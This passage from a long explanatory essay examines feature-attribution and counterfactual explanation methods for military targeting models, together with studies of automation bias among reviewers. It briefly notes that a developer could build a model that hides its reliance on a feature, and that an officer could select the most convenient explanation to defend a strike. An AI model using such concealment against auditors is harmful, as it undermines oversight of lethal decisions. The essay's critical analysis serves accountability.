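Contact has gone from the largest contribution to none, although Yusuf, his data and the model are the same. Both results are correct because they compare him with different people. The top row shows why Yusuf scores higher than someone with an empty record, and the second shows why he scores higher than other people who have contacted a flagged number. Contact cannot account for the second difference because they all share it. The zero does not mean that the model ignores contact, since Yusuf would score only 32 without it.

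People also ordinarily explain things by contrast, according to a social science review cited in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) conclude that whoever wants the explanation should deliberately choose a reference group that fits the question. In one of their tests, a model of loan defaults rejected an applicant with a high income. Measured against all applicants, the applicant's credit rating, income and debt level each contributed 0.00 to a score of 0.28. Measured against only the applicants whom the model accepted, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. These amounts are small, but someone who saw only the first calculation would have thought the three features played no part in the rejection.

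In targeting, the choice of reference group could hide the item that most needs checking. If an army scores only people within two calls of a suspect, everyone in its data has a link to a suspect. An attribution that uses those people as the reference group will give that link little or no credit for a person's score, even if the person is in the group because of a wrong number.

The bottom row of the table shows how larger groups work. Merrick and Taly prove that, when the calculation fills in missing features from a reference group, the contributions are the average of those from separate comparisons with each member. This average can hide large contributions when positive and negative values cancel out. When they explained one forecast of hourly bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average contribution of only 3 out of 210 rentals because its values had mostly cancelled out, yet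 it was the largest contribution in more than 60 per cent of the separate comparisons. The average is also uncertain when the sample is small. With 100 reference examples, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hour's contribution ran from −36 to 15 rentals.

When features go together, the explanation also depends on how the program replaces a feature it removes. It can use values drawn without regard to the rest of the person's record, or values that usually accompany what remains. Merrick and Taly illustrate the difference with a made-up hiring model that accepts every man and no women, and doesn't use applicants' ability to lift heavy loads. In their data, all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the second method divides the credit equally between his sex and his lifting, whereas a faithful explanation, one that reports what the model relied on, would give lifting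 no credit.

The first way gives no credit to a feature the program didn't use, but it can create people who could not exist, such as a phone user who passes sixty masts without leaving his street. Researchers disagree about which problem is worse. The first way seems better for a reviewer who wants to know what a targeting program used, since the second could attribute the score to a feature the program never had.

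An audit record that contains only "S 22, T 28, C 34" is therefore incomplete. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a checklist for reporting attributions that includes the reference group, how missing features were filled in, the number of samples and the random seeds. A targeting log would need all of these and a copy of the reference data from the day of the score.

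### What would have kept him off the list

Contributions explain Yusuf's score, but whether he is listed also depends on the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70. He would score 44 without the SIM swapping, 38 without the route, and 32 without the contact, so removing any one of the three signs would keep him off the list.

Each of these is a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change in the data that would have changed the model's result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the bank would have lent to someone earning £45,000. One decision can have several such explanations, and the paper argues that giving a varied set of them is often more useful than finding the smallest change.

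Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define the idea exactly for sets of features. Let *D(x)* be the decision about a person with record *x*, and let *x*<sub>E</sub> be the same record after someone has replaced the features in the set *E* with stand-in values. Then *E* is a counterfactual explanation if

$$D(x_E)\neq D(x)\quad\text{and}\quad D(x_{E'})=D(x)\ \text{for every smaller set } E'\subset E$$

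The second condition excludes unnecessary features. At a threshold of 70, removing S and T together would also clear Yusuf, but the pair does not count because removing either one alone is enough.

The results change with the threshold, while the contributions stay at 22, 28 and 34 throughout:

| Threshold | Smallest removals that keep Yusuf off the list |
|---|---|
| 70 | S alone, T alone, or C alone |
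| 40 | T alone, or C alone |
| 35 | C alone, or S and T together |

This differs from ranking the data by contribution, which puts contact first and SIM swapping last. A reviewer in a hurry might use that ranking and check only the contact. At a threshold of 70 that would be a mistake. If the SIM record is wrong, perhaps because a shop assistant borrowed the card, Yusuf should not be on the list. At a threshold of 40, correcting the SIM record would not be enough to take him off the list, even though SIM swapping still contributes 22 points.

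Fernández-Loría and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which one of three features has the largest Shapley value but removing it can never change the decision. The feature adds a lot to the score, but only for people already over the threshold. They also show that calculating Shapley values for the decision instead of the score does not solve the problem. Two features can each get a value of one half whether changing either one would reverse the decision or both must change.

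Counterfactual explanations also depend on a hidden choice, the stand-in value that replaces the real one. Removing a yes-or-no sign is simple, but a count such as Idris's 41 handsets could be replaced with many different numbers. If the stand-in is one handset, the number for a typical phone user, his score drops well below 70. If it is 38, a plausible number for a phone repairer, the score hardly changes. The log should include the stand-in values for the same reason it should include the reference group.

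Wachter and colleagues were thinking of people like the loan applicant, who could use the explanation to contest a decision or get a better one next time. A man on a target list gets no explanation. An army would also worry that fighters could use one to learn how to stay below the threshold, as companies worry that customers will game their systems. But the list of small changes is useful to a reviewer inside the army, because it shows which records somebody must verify before anyone relies on the result.

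### Exact calculation for decision trees

Three signs give eight combinations to score, but SKYNET's 80 features would give 2<sup>80</sup>, more than a million billion billion, so nobody could apply the Shapley formula directly.

Decision trees make it possible to calculate the contributions without listing all the combinations. Each branch tests a limited number of features, and only those features can affect whether a person reaches its end. A method named TreeSHAP goes through the branches and calculates each one's effect on the contributions. The contributions for a whole forest are the averages of those for its trees.

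For *T* trees with *L* endpoints each and a depth of *D* questions, the number of steps grows roughly as *T* × *L* × *D*<sup>2</sup>. A forest of 500 trees with 100 endpoints each and a depth of 10 would need about 5 million steps for one person, which a laptop can run easily.

Sarpong and Commey explain that TreeSHAP has two versions. One fills in missing features from a reference group that the user supplies, and the other uses the proportions of training examples that went down each branch. When features are correlated, as travel and the number of phone masts surely are, the two versions can produce different contributions for the same person. The arithmetic is exact in both, but they calculate different quantities.

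### Approximating the model near one person

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, needs no access to a model's workings. A program makes many altered copies of a person's record, sends them to the model for scoring, and fits a simple formula to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The program looks for the formula *g* that minimises

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl[f(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2+\Omega(g)$$

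where *f(z)* is the model's score for the altered copy *z*, π*(z)* is the weight of that copy, and Ω*(g)* is a penalty for complicated formulas. Usually *g* is a weighted sum of features, and the weights serve as the contributions.

The method assumes that the model behaves almost like a weighted sum close to the person in question. Yusuf's model does not, so the answer depends on what "close" means. With no penalty for complexity, three ways of weighting the copies give:

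| Weighting | S | T | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Yusuf and the three copies that lack one sign | 42 | 48 | 54 | 144 |
| All eight combinations equally | 21 | 27 | 33 | 81 |
| The weights that reproduce Shapley values | 22 | 28 | 34 | 84 |

The middle row comes from a formula that gives Yusuf a score of 71, although the model gave him 86. The threshold is 75, so the explanation would describe a man the model had not flagged. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights in the last row, which make the formula's score equal the model's for both Yusuf and the person with no signs.

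The signs are in the same order in all three rows here, but the order may differ between rows in a model with more features. When there are too many copies to score them all, the program scores a random sample, so two runs can give different explanations. A reviewer can at least compare *g* with the model's real score and reject the explanation if the gap is large.

### Neural networks and images

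Armies also use models that find vehicles or buildings in pictures, and most of these are neural networks. Their scores usually change smoothly as the inputs change, so analysts can calculate a gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input increases slightly and the others stay fixed.

The gradient at the person's actual values can misrepresent how much an input contributed to the score. Sarpong and Commey use the function 1 − e<sup>−5x</sup>, which rises from 0 to 0.993 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. At *x* = 1 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.034, so the gradient makes the model's only input look unimportant.

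Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the slopes along a straight line from a reference input *x′* to the actual input *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Suppose a neural network calculates Yusuf's score by the rule given earlier, but with signs *s*, *t* and *c* that can take any value from 0 to 1:

$$f=2+6s+12t+18c+12(st+sc+tc)+12stc$$

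On the line from no signs to all three, each sign equals α, and the slope for SIM swapping is 6 + 24α + 12α<sup>2</sup>. Integrating this slope from α = 0 to α = 1 gives 6 + 12 + 4 = 22. The same calculation gives 28 for the route and 34 for the contact. These results match the Shapley values because of the special form of this rule. Another network could give the same eight scores but behave differently at the values in between, so its integrated gradients could be different.

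The contributions add up to the difference between the two scores if the model is smooth enough along the line. In practice, a computer adds up about 20 to 300 small steps. The method doesn't work on an ordinary random forest, because its score stays flat and then jumps when an input crosses a threshold in one of its trees.

In a picture, every pixel is an input, and the result is a map of the pixels that raised or lowered the score. Programmers often use an all-black image as the reference. The factor *x*<sub>i</sub> − *x′*<sub>i</sub> is then zero for every black pixel, so the map shows no contribution from the pixels of a black lorry, even if the model recognised the lorry by its colour. A blurred copy of the picture usually makes a better reference. With any reference, the map shows where the important pixels are, but not what the model took them for. If it highlights the roof of a van,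 for example, it doesn't show whether the model mistook a ladder there for a rocket launcher.

### Reasons that guarantee the result

A logic-based explanation is a small set of facts that is enough to guarantee the model's decision, whatever the rest of the record contains. Write *c*<sub>i</sub> for the person's actual value on feature *i*. A set of features *E* is a sufficient reason for flagging him if

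$$x_i=c_i\ \text{for all } i\in E\ \Longrightarrow\ D(x)=\text{flagged}$$

and it is minimal if the guarantee fails when anyone takes a feature out of *E*.

At a threshold of 70, Yusuf's only sufficient reason contains all three signs. At 40, the route and the contact are enough, since they give a score of at least 44 with or without SIM swapping. At 35, there are two minimal sufficient reasons, the route with the contact and SIM swapping with the contact.

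*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) describes VoTE-XAI, a program that finds such reasons for collections of decision trees. It starts with every feature in the set and deletes them one at a time, putting a feature back if the remaining values no longer guarantee the result. The reason it finds can depend on the order of deletion. At the threshold of 35, it finds one of Yusuf's two reasons if it deletes S first and the other if it deletes T first.

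One study compared VoTE-XAI with SHAP on a model that detects attacks on phone networks. VoTE-XAI's logic-based explanations were shorter than SHAP's and varied less among alerts for the same kind of attack. The two programs often selected different features, though VoTE-XAI included all those SHAP ranked highest. The study's main comparison covers only correct alerts, whereas someone reviewing a target list would mainly be looking for errors.

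A sufficient reason can show that reviewer that nothing else in a man's record would have changed the result, which contributions cannot show. If two signs guarantee that the model flags him, it would have done so even if he had a fixed address or years of ordinary work calls. If a few weak signs are enough, that would be a good argument against relying on the model at all.

The program needs the model's internal structure to give this guarantee, so an outside investigator who can only send in records and read the scores cannot use it. Because the guarantee covers every combination of the other features, even ones that no real person has, a reason can be longer than necessary.

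### Tracing a score to training examples

All these methods take the trained model as given. But if one of the SIM swappers in the training data was wrongly labelled a fighter, part of Yusuf's score may come from that mistake.

The direct test is to train the model again without example *j* and score Yusuf a second time. The influence of the example is the difference:

$$\Delta_j=f_{\text{all}}(x)-f_{\text{without }j}(x)$$

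The NSA's analysts had already done most of this work when they tested SKYNET by leaving out one courier at a time. If they had also rescored Zaidan each time, they would have learned how much each courier had added to his score. The random choices in training must be the same in every run, because a random forest can give a slightly different score even when trained on the same data.

Removing one training example at a time can miss errors that came from the same source. Suppose Yusuf ends up on a branch of a decision tree with twelve training examples, ten of them labelled as fighters, so his score is 10/12, or 83 per cent. Removing one of the ten, with the tree's questions unchanged, lowers the score to 9/11, or 82 per cent, so no single label seems to matter much. But suppose one informer supplied all ten names and lied. Removing all ten examples gives 0/2, a score of zero. A reviewer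 should therefore test the effect of removing all the labels from one source together.

Training a large model thousands of times is expensive. For models with gradients, an influence estimate gives an approximate answer without retraining:

$$\Delta_j\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell_j$$

θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts, *n* is the number of examples, ℓ<sub>j</sub> is the model's error on example *j*, and *H* describes how sharply the average error curves around the trained model. The last two factors estimate how θ would shift if example *j* were removed, and the first converts that shift into a change in Yusuf's score.

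The estimate assumes that training ended at the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface and that removing one example would move this point only slightly. The first assumption is often false for large neural networks. The second is false when there are only seven couriers in the training data, but retraining without one of them then takes little enough compute to measure the effect directly.

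### Models that people can read directly

The methods above exist because people cannot follow the original model. For a simple model, as Lundberg and Lee put it, the best explanation is the model itself. In Idris's table, for example, anyone can see that his 41 handsets added 31 points to his score, without choosing a method, a sample or a random seed.

Even a table needs a reference group when someone asks why one person scored higher than others. If a model is a weighted sum and its features are independent, the Shapley contribution of a feature is

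$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$$

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight and *x̄*<sub>i</sub> is the reference group's average. Suppose that the other phone repairers in Idris's town get 29 points on average for their handsets. Then his handsets explain 31 points of the difference between him and someone who gets none, but only 2 points of the difference between him and other repairers. The table is the same in both comparisons.

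A list of contributions is valid only for the person it was calculated for, though it may look like such a table. If a reviewer applies Yusuf's values (start at 2, then add 22, 28 and 34) to a man with only the route and the contact, the total is 64, but the model gives that man 44. The points in a real table apply to everybody, so an inspector can read the table and object to a rule before anyone has been flagged.

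An army might be able to use a readable model instead of a forest. Yusuf's model would fit on a page if its table had extra rows for the combinations. But 80 features have 3,160 possible pairs and 82,160 possible groups of three, and a table with all of them would be no easier to read than a forest. A short table has to leave most of them out. Lundberg and Lee say that complex models are often the most accurate on large datasets. To check whether this general observation holds for its own data, an army could train both kinds of model and compare their errors. If the short table did about as well, the army would have little reason to prefer the forest.

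An investigator explaining a past strike has to examine the model that the army used that day, so a readable replacement does not help. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that building an understandable system and explaining an existing system's decisions are separate tasks.

### Attribution and membership of an armed group

SIM swapping helped cause Yusuf's score. Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing that entry and running the model again. But no experiment on the model can show whether SIM swapping has anything to do with membership of an armed group, because that depends on facts outside the model.

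Fernández-Loría et al. and Wachter et al. both make this distinction. Wachter et al. give the example of somebody who thinks a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. This may correctly explain the belief, but it is no evidence that the person is trustworthy. Sarpong and Commey warn that published studies often treat attributions as causes of the thing the model is meant to predict, which requires strong assumptions about how the data came about.

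A feature can be useful evidence of membership without causing it. But the strength of the evidence depends on how common the feature is among fighters and among everyone else, and Yusuf's 34 points for contact don't show either figure. Suppose he lives in Idris's town, where 500 of the 100,000 phone users are fighters, and that 80 per cent of the fighters and 2 per cent of the others have contacted a flagged number. Then 400 fighters and 1,990 other people have made such contact, so about 17 per cent of the people who have are fighters.

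An army would have to get those percentages from people whose status it had established independently of the model. Even accurate percentages would only describe a group, so to find out what Yusuf himself does, somebody would still have to learn why he called the flagged number and what he was doing on that road.

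## Experiments on whether explanations are correct and help reviewers

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the military sensor maker HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a hypothetical scenario to illustrate how an explanation could expose a mistake. A submarine's image classifier gives no clear answer on whether a boat is military or civilian. An officer asks for an explanation, and the screen colours the parts of the picture that raised each score. The "military" score depends on a fishing boat's harpoon, so the officer disregards that score.

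The scenario is an illustration that nobody ran as an experiment. The coloured map would work at sea only if it were a faithful explanation and the officer drew the right conclusion from it. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately.

### Image maps that survive a scrambled model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer, Muelly and colleagues took a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and replaced its trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A network with random weights has lost what it learned, so a map of the pixels it relies on should change a great deal.

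Some maps changed, including those made from plain gradients. Guided backpropagation traces a score back to the pixels and keeps only the positive signals, but its maps barely changed while the researchers randomised the upper layers. These maps still showed a crisp outline of the object, much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, perhaps because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values, which still show the object's shape.

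In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the training examples. These networks had learned nothing general about the objects, yet some methods produced similar maps for them and for networks trained on the correct labels.

Users find such maps intuitive, according to a guide from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. That makes the failures harder to notice, because a neat outline around a lorry seems to justify the model's label.

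Passing these tests doesn't prove much, since a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. The result also depends on the order in which researchers randomise the layers and on how they measure similarity, according to work cited in *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025). A clear failure is more informative. An army could run a version of the second test on phone records by training another model on shuffled labels and explaining Idris's score again. If the handset changes received about the same credit as before, the explanation would probably reflect his data more than what the original model had learned.

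### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 84 per cent of whom had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. The researchers then compared six attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets of criminal records, credit applications, news articles and photographs, and found that the methods often disagreed. For each pair of methods, they checked how many of the top features matched, whether those features were in the same order, and whether both methods agreed on which features had raised or lowered the score.

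They also showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

Two methods may disagree harmlessly because they use different reference groups. Changing the reference group changed Yusuf's contributions without making either result wrong. But if one list shows night journeys raising a man's score and another shows them lowering it, a reviewer cannot safely use either until somebody finds out why they differ.

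Because the methods disagree, an officer who wanted to defend a strike could also run six of them and file the explanation that put a suspicious phone call first. The army could prevent this abuse by committing to one method and its settings before the model scores anyone.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Suppose that two invented models score people only by how many night journeys they made, and that the threshold is 70:

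| Night journeys | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 50 | 90 |
| 5 | 74 | 74 |

A man with five journeys scores 74 under both model A and model B. Compared with someone who made none, his journeys contribute 64 points under either model, because the contributions must add up to the difference between his score and that person's. Suppose a reviewer suspects that one of the five journeys is a recording error. Removing it would take the man off the list under model A but not under model B, and the reviewer can't tell from the figure of 64 which model the army is using.

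*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. It covers methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose contributions add up in this way and whose contributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of the contributions for each. The theorems also assume that the class of possible models is fairly rich, as it is for neural networks, and that the user has only the attribution to go on.

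Under these assumptions, take any rule for guessing from the attribution whether a change in the data would affect the model in some particular way. Its sensitivity is how often it correctly answers yes, and its specificity is how often it correctly answers no, each measured on the model for which the rule does worst. Then

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\leq 1$$

A coin toss already reaches 1, with a half for each.

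This result covers the worst case, so attributions may still be useful for some models an army might build. It also doesn't apply when the user knows that the model is simple, such as a weighted sum. Anyone who can run the model can easily avoid the problem by deleting the doubtful journey and scoring the man again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test once the user has decided exactly what they need to know. A reviewer of a target list would usually do this by asking for a counterfactual explanation instead of a list of contributions.

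### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real model's decision. Seth and Sankarapu consider this a central obstacle to comparing explanation methods. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) avoids the problem by using synthetic data. Each of its three tasks has 20 features, and only five or six of them affect the right answer. Katakam, who works at the finance company Credit Karma, trained neural networks on these tasks and compared five attribution methods, including Katakam's own.

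The table shows how much credit each method gave to the irrelevant features, so lower figures are better. The last row shows the score a method would get by dividing the credit equally among all 20 features.

| Method | Weighted sums | Curved relationships | Combinations of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's method) | 6.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| SHAP | 16.0% | 40.9% | 49.6% |
| LIME | 17.2% | 61.9% | 62.9% |
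| Integrated gradients | 24.5% | 45.3% | 52.6% |
| Gradient times input | 29.9% | 46.1% | 53.6% |
| Equal credit | 75% | 75% | 70% |

When the answer depended on combinations of features, as Yusuf's score does, even the best method assigned two fifths of the credit to features that did not affect the answer.

No method was best on every test. LIME found 91.5 per cent of the most important features on the weighted sums, against 89.5 per cent for Katakam's method, and SHAP was ahead by a tenth of a percentage point on the curved relationships. On two real datasets, about incomes and credit card defaults, Katakam removed the features that each method ranked highest, retrained the network, and measured how far its accuracy fell. The falls were almost the same for all five methods. Integrated gradients came first on incomes, where Katakam's method came last, and LIME came first on defaults.

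The known answers in the invented tasks describe the formula that produced the data, but the network may have learned something else. On the two harder tasks it fitted every training example, including ones that Katakam had deliberately mislabelled with random noise, so it had probably come to rely on some of the irrelevant features. The benchmark would penalise an explanation that faithfully reported this reliance. Katakam's method may therefore lead partly because it describes the data better than it describes the network. That would be a serious fault in targeting, where the reviewer most needs to see the features that the model should not have used.

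Katakam also tested only neural networks, whereas SKYNET was a random forest. On the invented tasks, Katakam left out every case the network got wrong, so the benchmark provides no evidence that any of the five methods can be trusted when a nomination is mistaken.

### Features that rise and fall together

Surprisingly, removing the top 5 to 10 per cent of features from the income data slightly raised the network's accuracy for four of the five methods, from 81.5 to about 82 per cent. Katakam suggests that the removed features were correlated with others, so the retrained network could get the same information from those others.

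Correlated features can also make an attribution unstable. Suppose that, in an army's training data, people who use many phone masts also travel long distances, so that each person has the same value, between 0 and 1, for both. These three models then give everyone in the data the same score:

| Model | Contribution of masts | Contribution of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 + 40 × masts | 40 | 0 |
| 10 + 40 × distance | 0 | 40 |
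| 10 + 20 × masts + 20 × distance | 20 | 20 |

The contributions are for a man with a value of 1 on both features, compared with someone with 0 on both. The data give no reason to prefer one model, so the choice may depend on the random numbers used in training. If the army retrains every month, the reason for flagging a man could switch from masts to distance while his score stays at 50.

The choice matters for someone whose records break the pattern. If faulty mast records give a man who never left town a 1 for masts and a 0 for distance, the first model scores him 50 and the second scores him 10.

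A random forest is usually steadier, because some of its trees use one feature and some use the other. But this divides the credit among related features. If ten travel features share 40 points equally, each gets 4, and a single phone-call feature with 9 points ranks first. A reviewer would do better to add up the contributions of related features, since travel gets 40 points in total in all three models above. Retraining the model several times and reporting the range would also show how much of an explanation is due to chance.

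Even a stable explanation may mislead, because a developer can build a model that hides its reliance on a feature.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme from 2017 to 2021 to develop explanations and test whether they helped people. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm, Wang and colleagues, 2021) looks back on that work. About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, and about 10,800 of them did so unsupervised, for instance through the crowdworking site Amazon Mechanical Turk, so most of the evidence doesn't come from soldiers or intelligence analysts.

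The research teams worked on analysing data, such as finding events of interest in images and video, and on understanding what an autonomous system would do. They typically compared people who saw only the AI's decisions with people who also saw explanations.

Users preferred to have explanations, but explanations improved their work only when the task was hard enough that they needed help. Explanations that took a lot of effort to interpret could make performance worse. Some teams found that explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, which is encouraging for anyone reviewing target nominations.

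These results support few broader conclusions, because the teams used different systems, tasks and measures, and the retrospective, written partly by people who ran the programme, doesn't combine their results into a single estimate. A preference for explanations is also weak evidence that they improve decisions, since people may like an explanation that misleads them.

### How people read an attribution

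Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, tested whether people can work out what an AI has decided from an attribution. They recruited 335 participants online, showed them five features of a wine, a person or a patch of forest, and asked which of two labels the AI had given it. One group saw only the features. Another also saw bars for the size of each feature's contribution, and a third saw bars for both its size and its direction. The table shows how many of their answers were correct:

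| Task | Features only | Size | Size and direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% |
| Forest type | 58.0% | 61.7% | 94.7% |
| Wine quality | 61.3% | 65.4% | 83.8% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. Size and direction together helped a lot on all three tasks. Size alone made a statistically significant difference only on the income task.

The researchers had already asked 20 students to think aloud while doing the same kind of task. When the bars showed both the size and direction of each factor's effect, all the students added up the bars on each side and chose the larger total. When the bars showed only size, some students looked for similar earlier cases, and others matched patterns in the bars or ignored the bars. So a targeting screen that lists a man's "most important factors" without showing whether each one raised or lowered his score would probably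 confuse some of its users.

Participants could get these high scores without knowing anything about wine or how the AI judged it, because adding up the bars nearly gives the answer. When the researchers removed the bars, people who had trained with size and direction scored 79.7, 56.6 and 66.7 per cent, which was not significantly better than the group that had never seen an explanation. Bin Rawshan and colleagues report lasting learning, but their detailed results support this only for the group that had trained with sizes, and only on wine.

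They also excluded 165 people, about a third of all who tried, for failing questions about how to read the screen. An army could train its analysts to pass such a test, but it should not assume they would pass without training.

The experiment did not ask participants to decide whether the AI was right, but a targeting analyst has to. The screen already shows that the model flagged Idris, and the analyst must notice that the flag is a mistake.

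### Higher trust and undetected mistakes

An explanation can increase trust without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose an analyst reviews 100 nominations, of which 70 are correct (all the numbers here are invented):

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct nominations approved, out of 70 | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong nominations approved, out of 30 | 15 | 21 |
| All approvals | 75 | 87 |
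| Right decisions overall | 75 | 75 |

Six more people are now wrongly on the target list, but a survey of users or a single accuracy figure would not reveal this, because the analyst trusts the model more and makes as many right decisions as before. An experiment on targeting would have to count approvals of wrong nominations separately.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein, Hofman and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its prediction, and others saw only the result. People who saw the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

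This conflicts with the DARPA teams' finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. An explanation that shows a single glaring error, such as the harpoon, is easy to act on, whereas a full set of weights may distract a reader from noticing that an apartment is unusual. Idris's case falls between these two, because "41 handsets" looks incriminating to an analyst who doesn't think of repair shops.

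What the analyst already knows therefore matters. Baber, McCormick and Apperley conclude in *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis* that whether two people agree about which features are relevant depends on what both of them know and have experienced. On their account, a full explanation also includes a belief about why certain features occur together and a policy that connects this belief to action, neither of which an attribution provides.

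### Automation bias in aircraft recognition

Two experiments measured how people respond to advice in a simple military task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and answer. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

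People who knew the least about AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for those with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

That may be so, but their main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so many of these changes may have been sensible.

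The second experiment comes closer to measuring automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the researchers looked at what happened when the AI was wrong. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. (The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether right or wrong.)

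Even the higher figures understate the effect on people who had been right. Only someone who starts with the right answer can switch to a wrong one, but the trial counts suggest that the percentages also include people who were wrong from the start. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers were as accurate in the rounds behind these percentages, about 11 per cent of the cadets who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one, as did about 35 per cent of the members of the public who started with the right answer.

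Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI protected the cadets, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Other possible explanations are that the cadets volunteered, that they took the test three years after the public did, and that they were much better at recognising aircraft, a difference the adjustment may not fully account for.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", although its advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description. The researchers take this as a sign of well-judged trust, but it seems less reassuring than that, because the cadets were responding to a label. A word like "validated" on a targeting screen might have the same effect.

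The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure seems to include people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change, so it is poor evidence that the groups distrusted the AI.

Neither experiment gave participants an explanation. Other recent research with American service members, such as Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), has focused on their attitudes towards military AI. No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether explanations help soldiers or intelligence analysts catch a targeting model's mistakes.

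### From aircraft pictures to target lists

The percentages from these experiments can't be applied directly to targeting. Several differences suggest that real reviewers would do worse:

- In the easier rounds, a careful participant could settle the question by comparing the wings and tail with the guide. Nothing in Idris's phone records settles whether he is a fighter.
- Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst usually opens a file because the model has already flagged someone, and so may never form an independent view.
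- The advice was wrong about half the time. Lyell and Coiera (2016), in a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

Other differences could make real reviewers more careful. They have more training than the public and can sometimes ask for more information. Horowitz and Kahn also cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise.

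In past accidents, crews have trusted automated systems both too much and too little. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which three people died after American Patriot missile systems misidentified friendly aircraft and crews followed an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian. An explanation that made crews more trusting might have helped in 1988 but done harm in 2003.

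The time limits are fairly realistic. Participants in the CoAX study averaged 35 minutes for 92 trials, or less than 23 seconds each, which is close to the 20 seconds that +972 reported for some reviews in Gaza (Israel's army says that its analysts examine targets independently). Participants had enough time to add up five bars, but an analyst would need longer to telephone an informer or find the shop in the raw records. An analyst might therefore learn what to check from a perfectly faithful explanation but have no time to check it.

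How analysts review a file may matter more than the explanation itself. A review by Romeo and Conti (2025) found that the most effective measures against automation bias make users think critically and verify the output themselves, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An army could, for instance, have analysts judge a file before they see the model's score.

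The army could also test all this on its own staff. It could plant nominations it knows are wrong among the real files in a training exercise, keep the usual time limits, and show explanations to half of the analysts. If explanations cut wrong approvals from 18 to 8 per cent, roughly the gap between the public and the cadets, about 175 planted errors in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The army would need more if a few analysts handled most of the files, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

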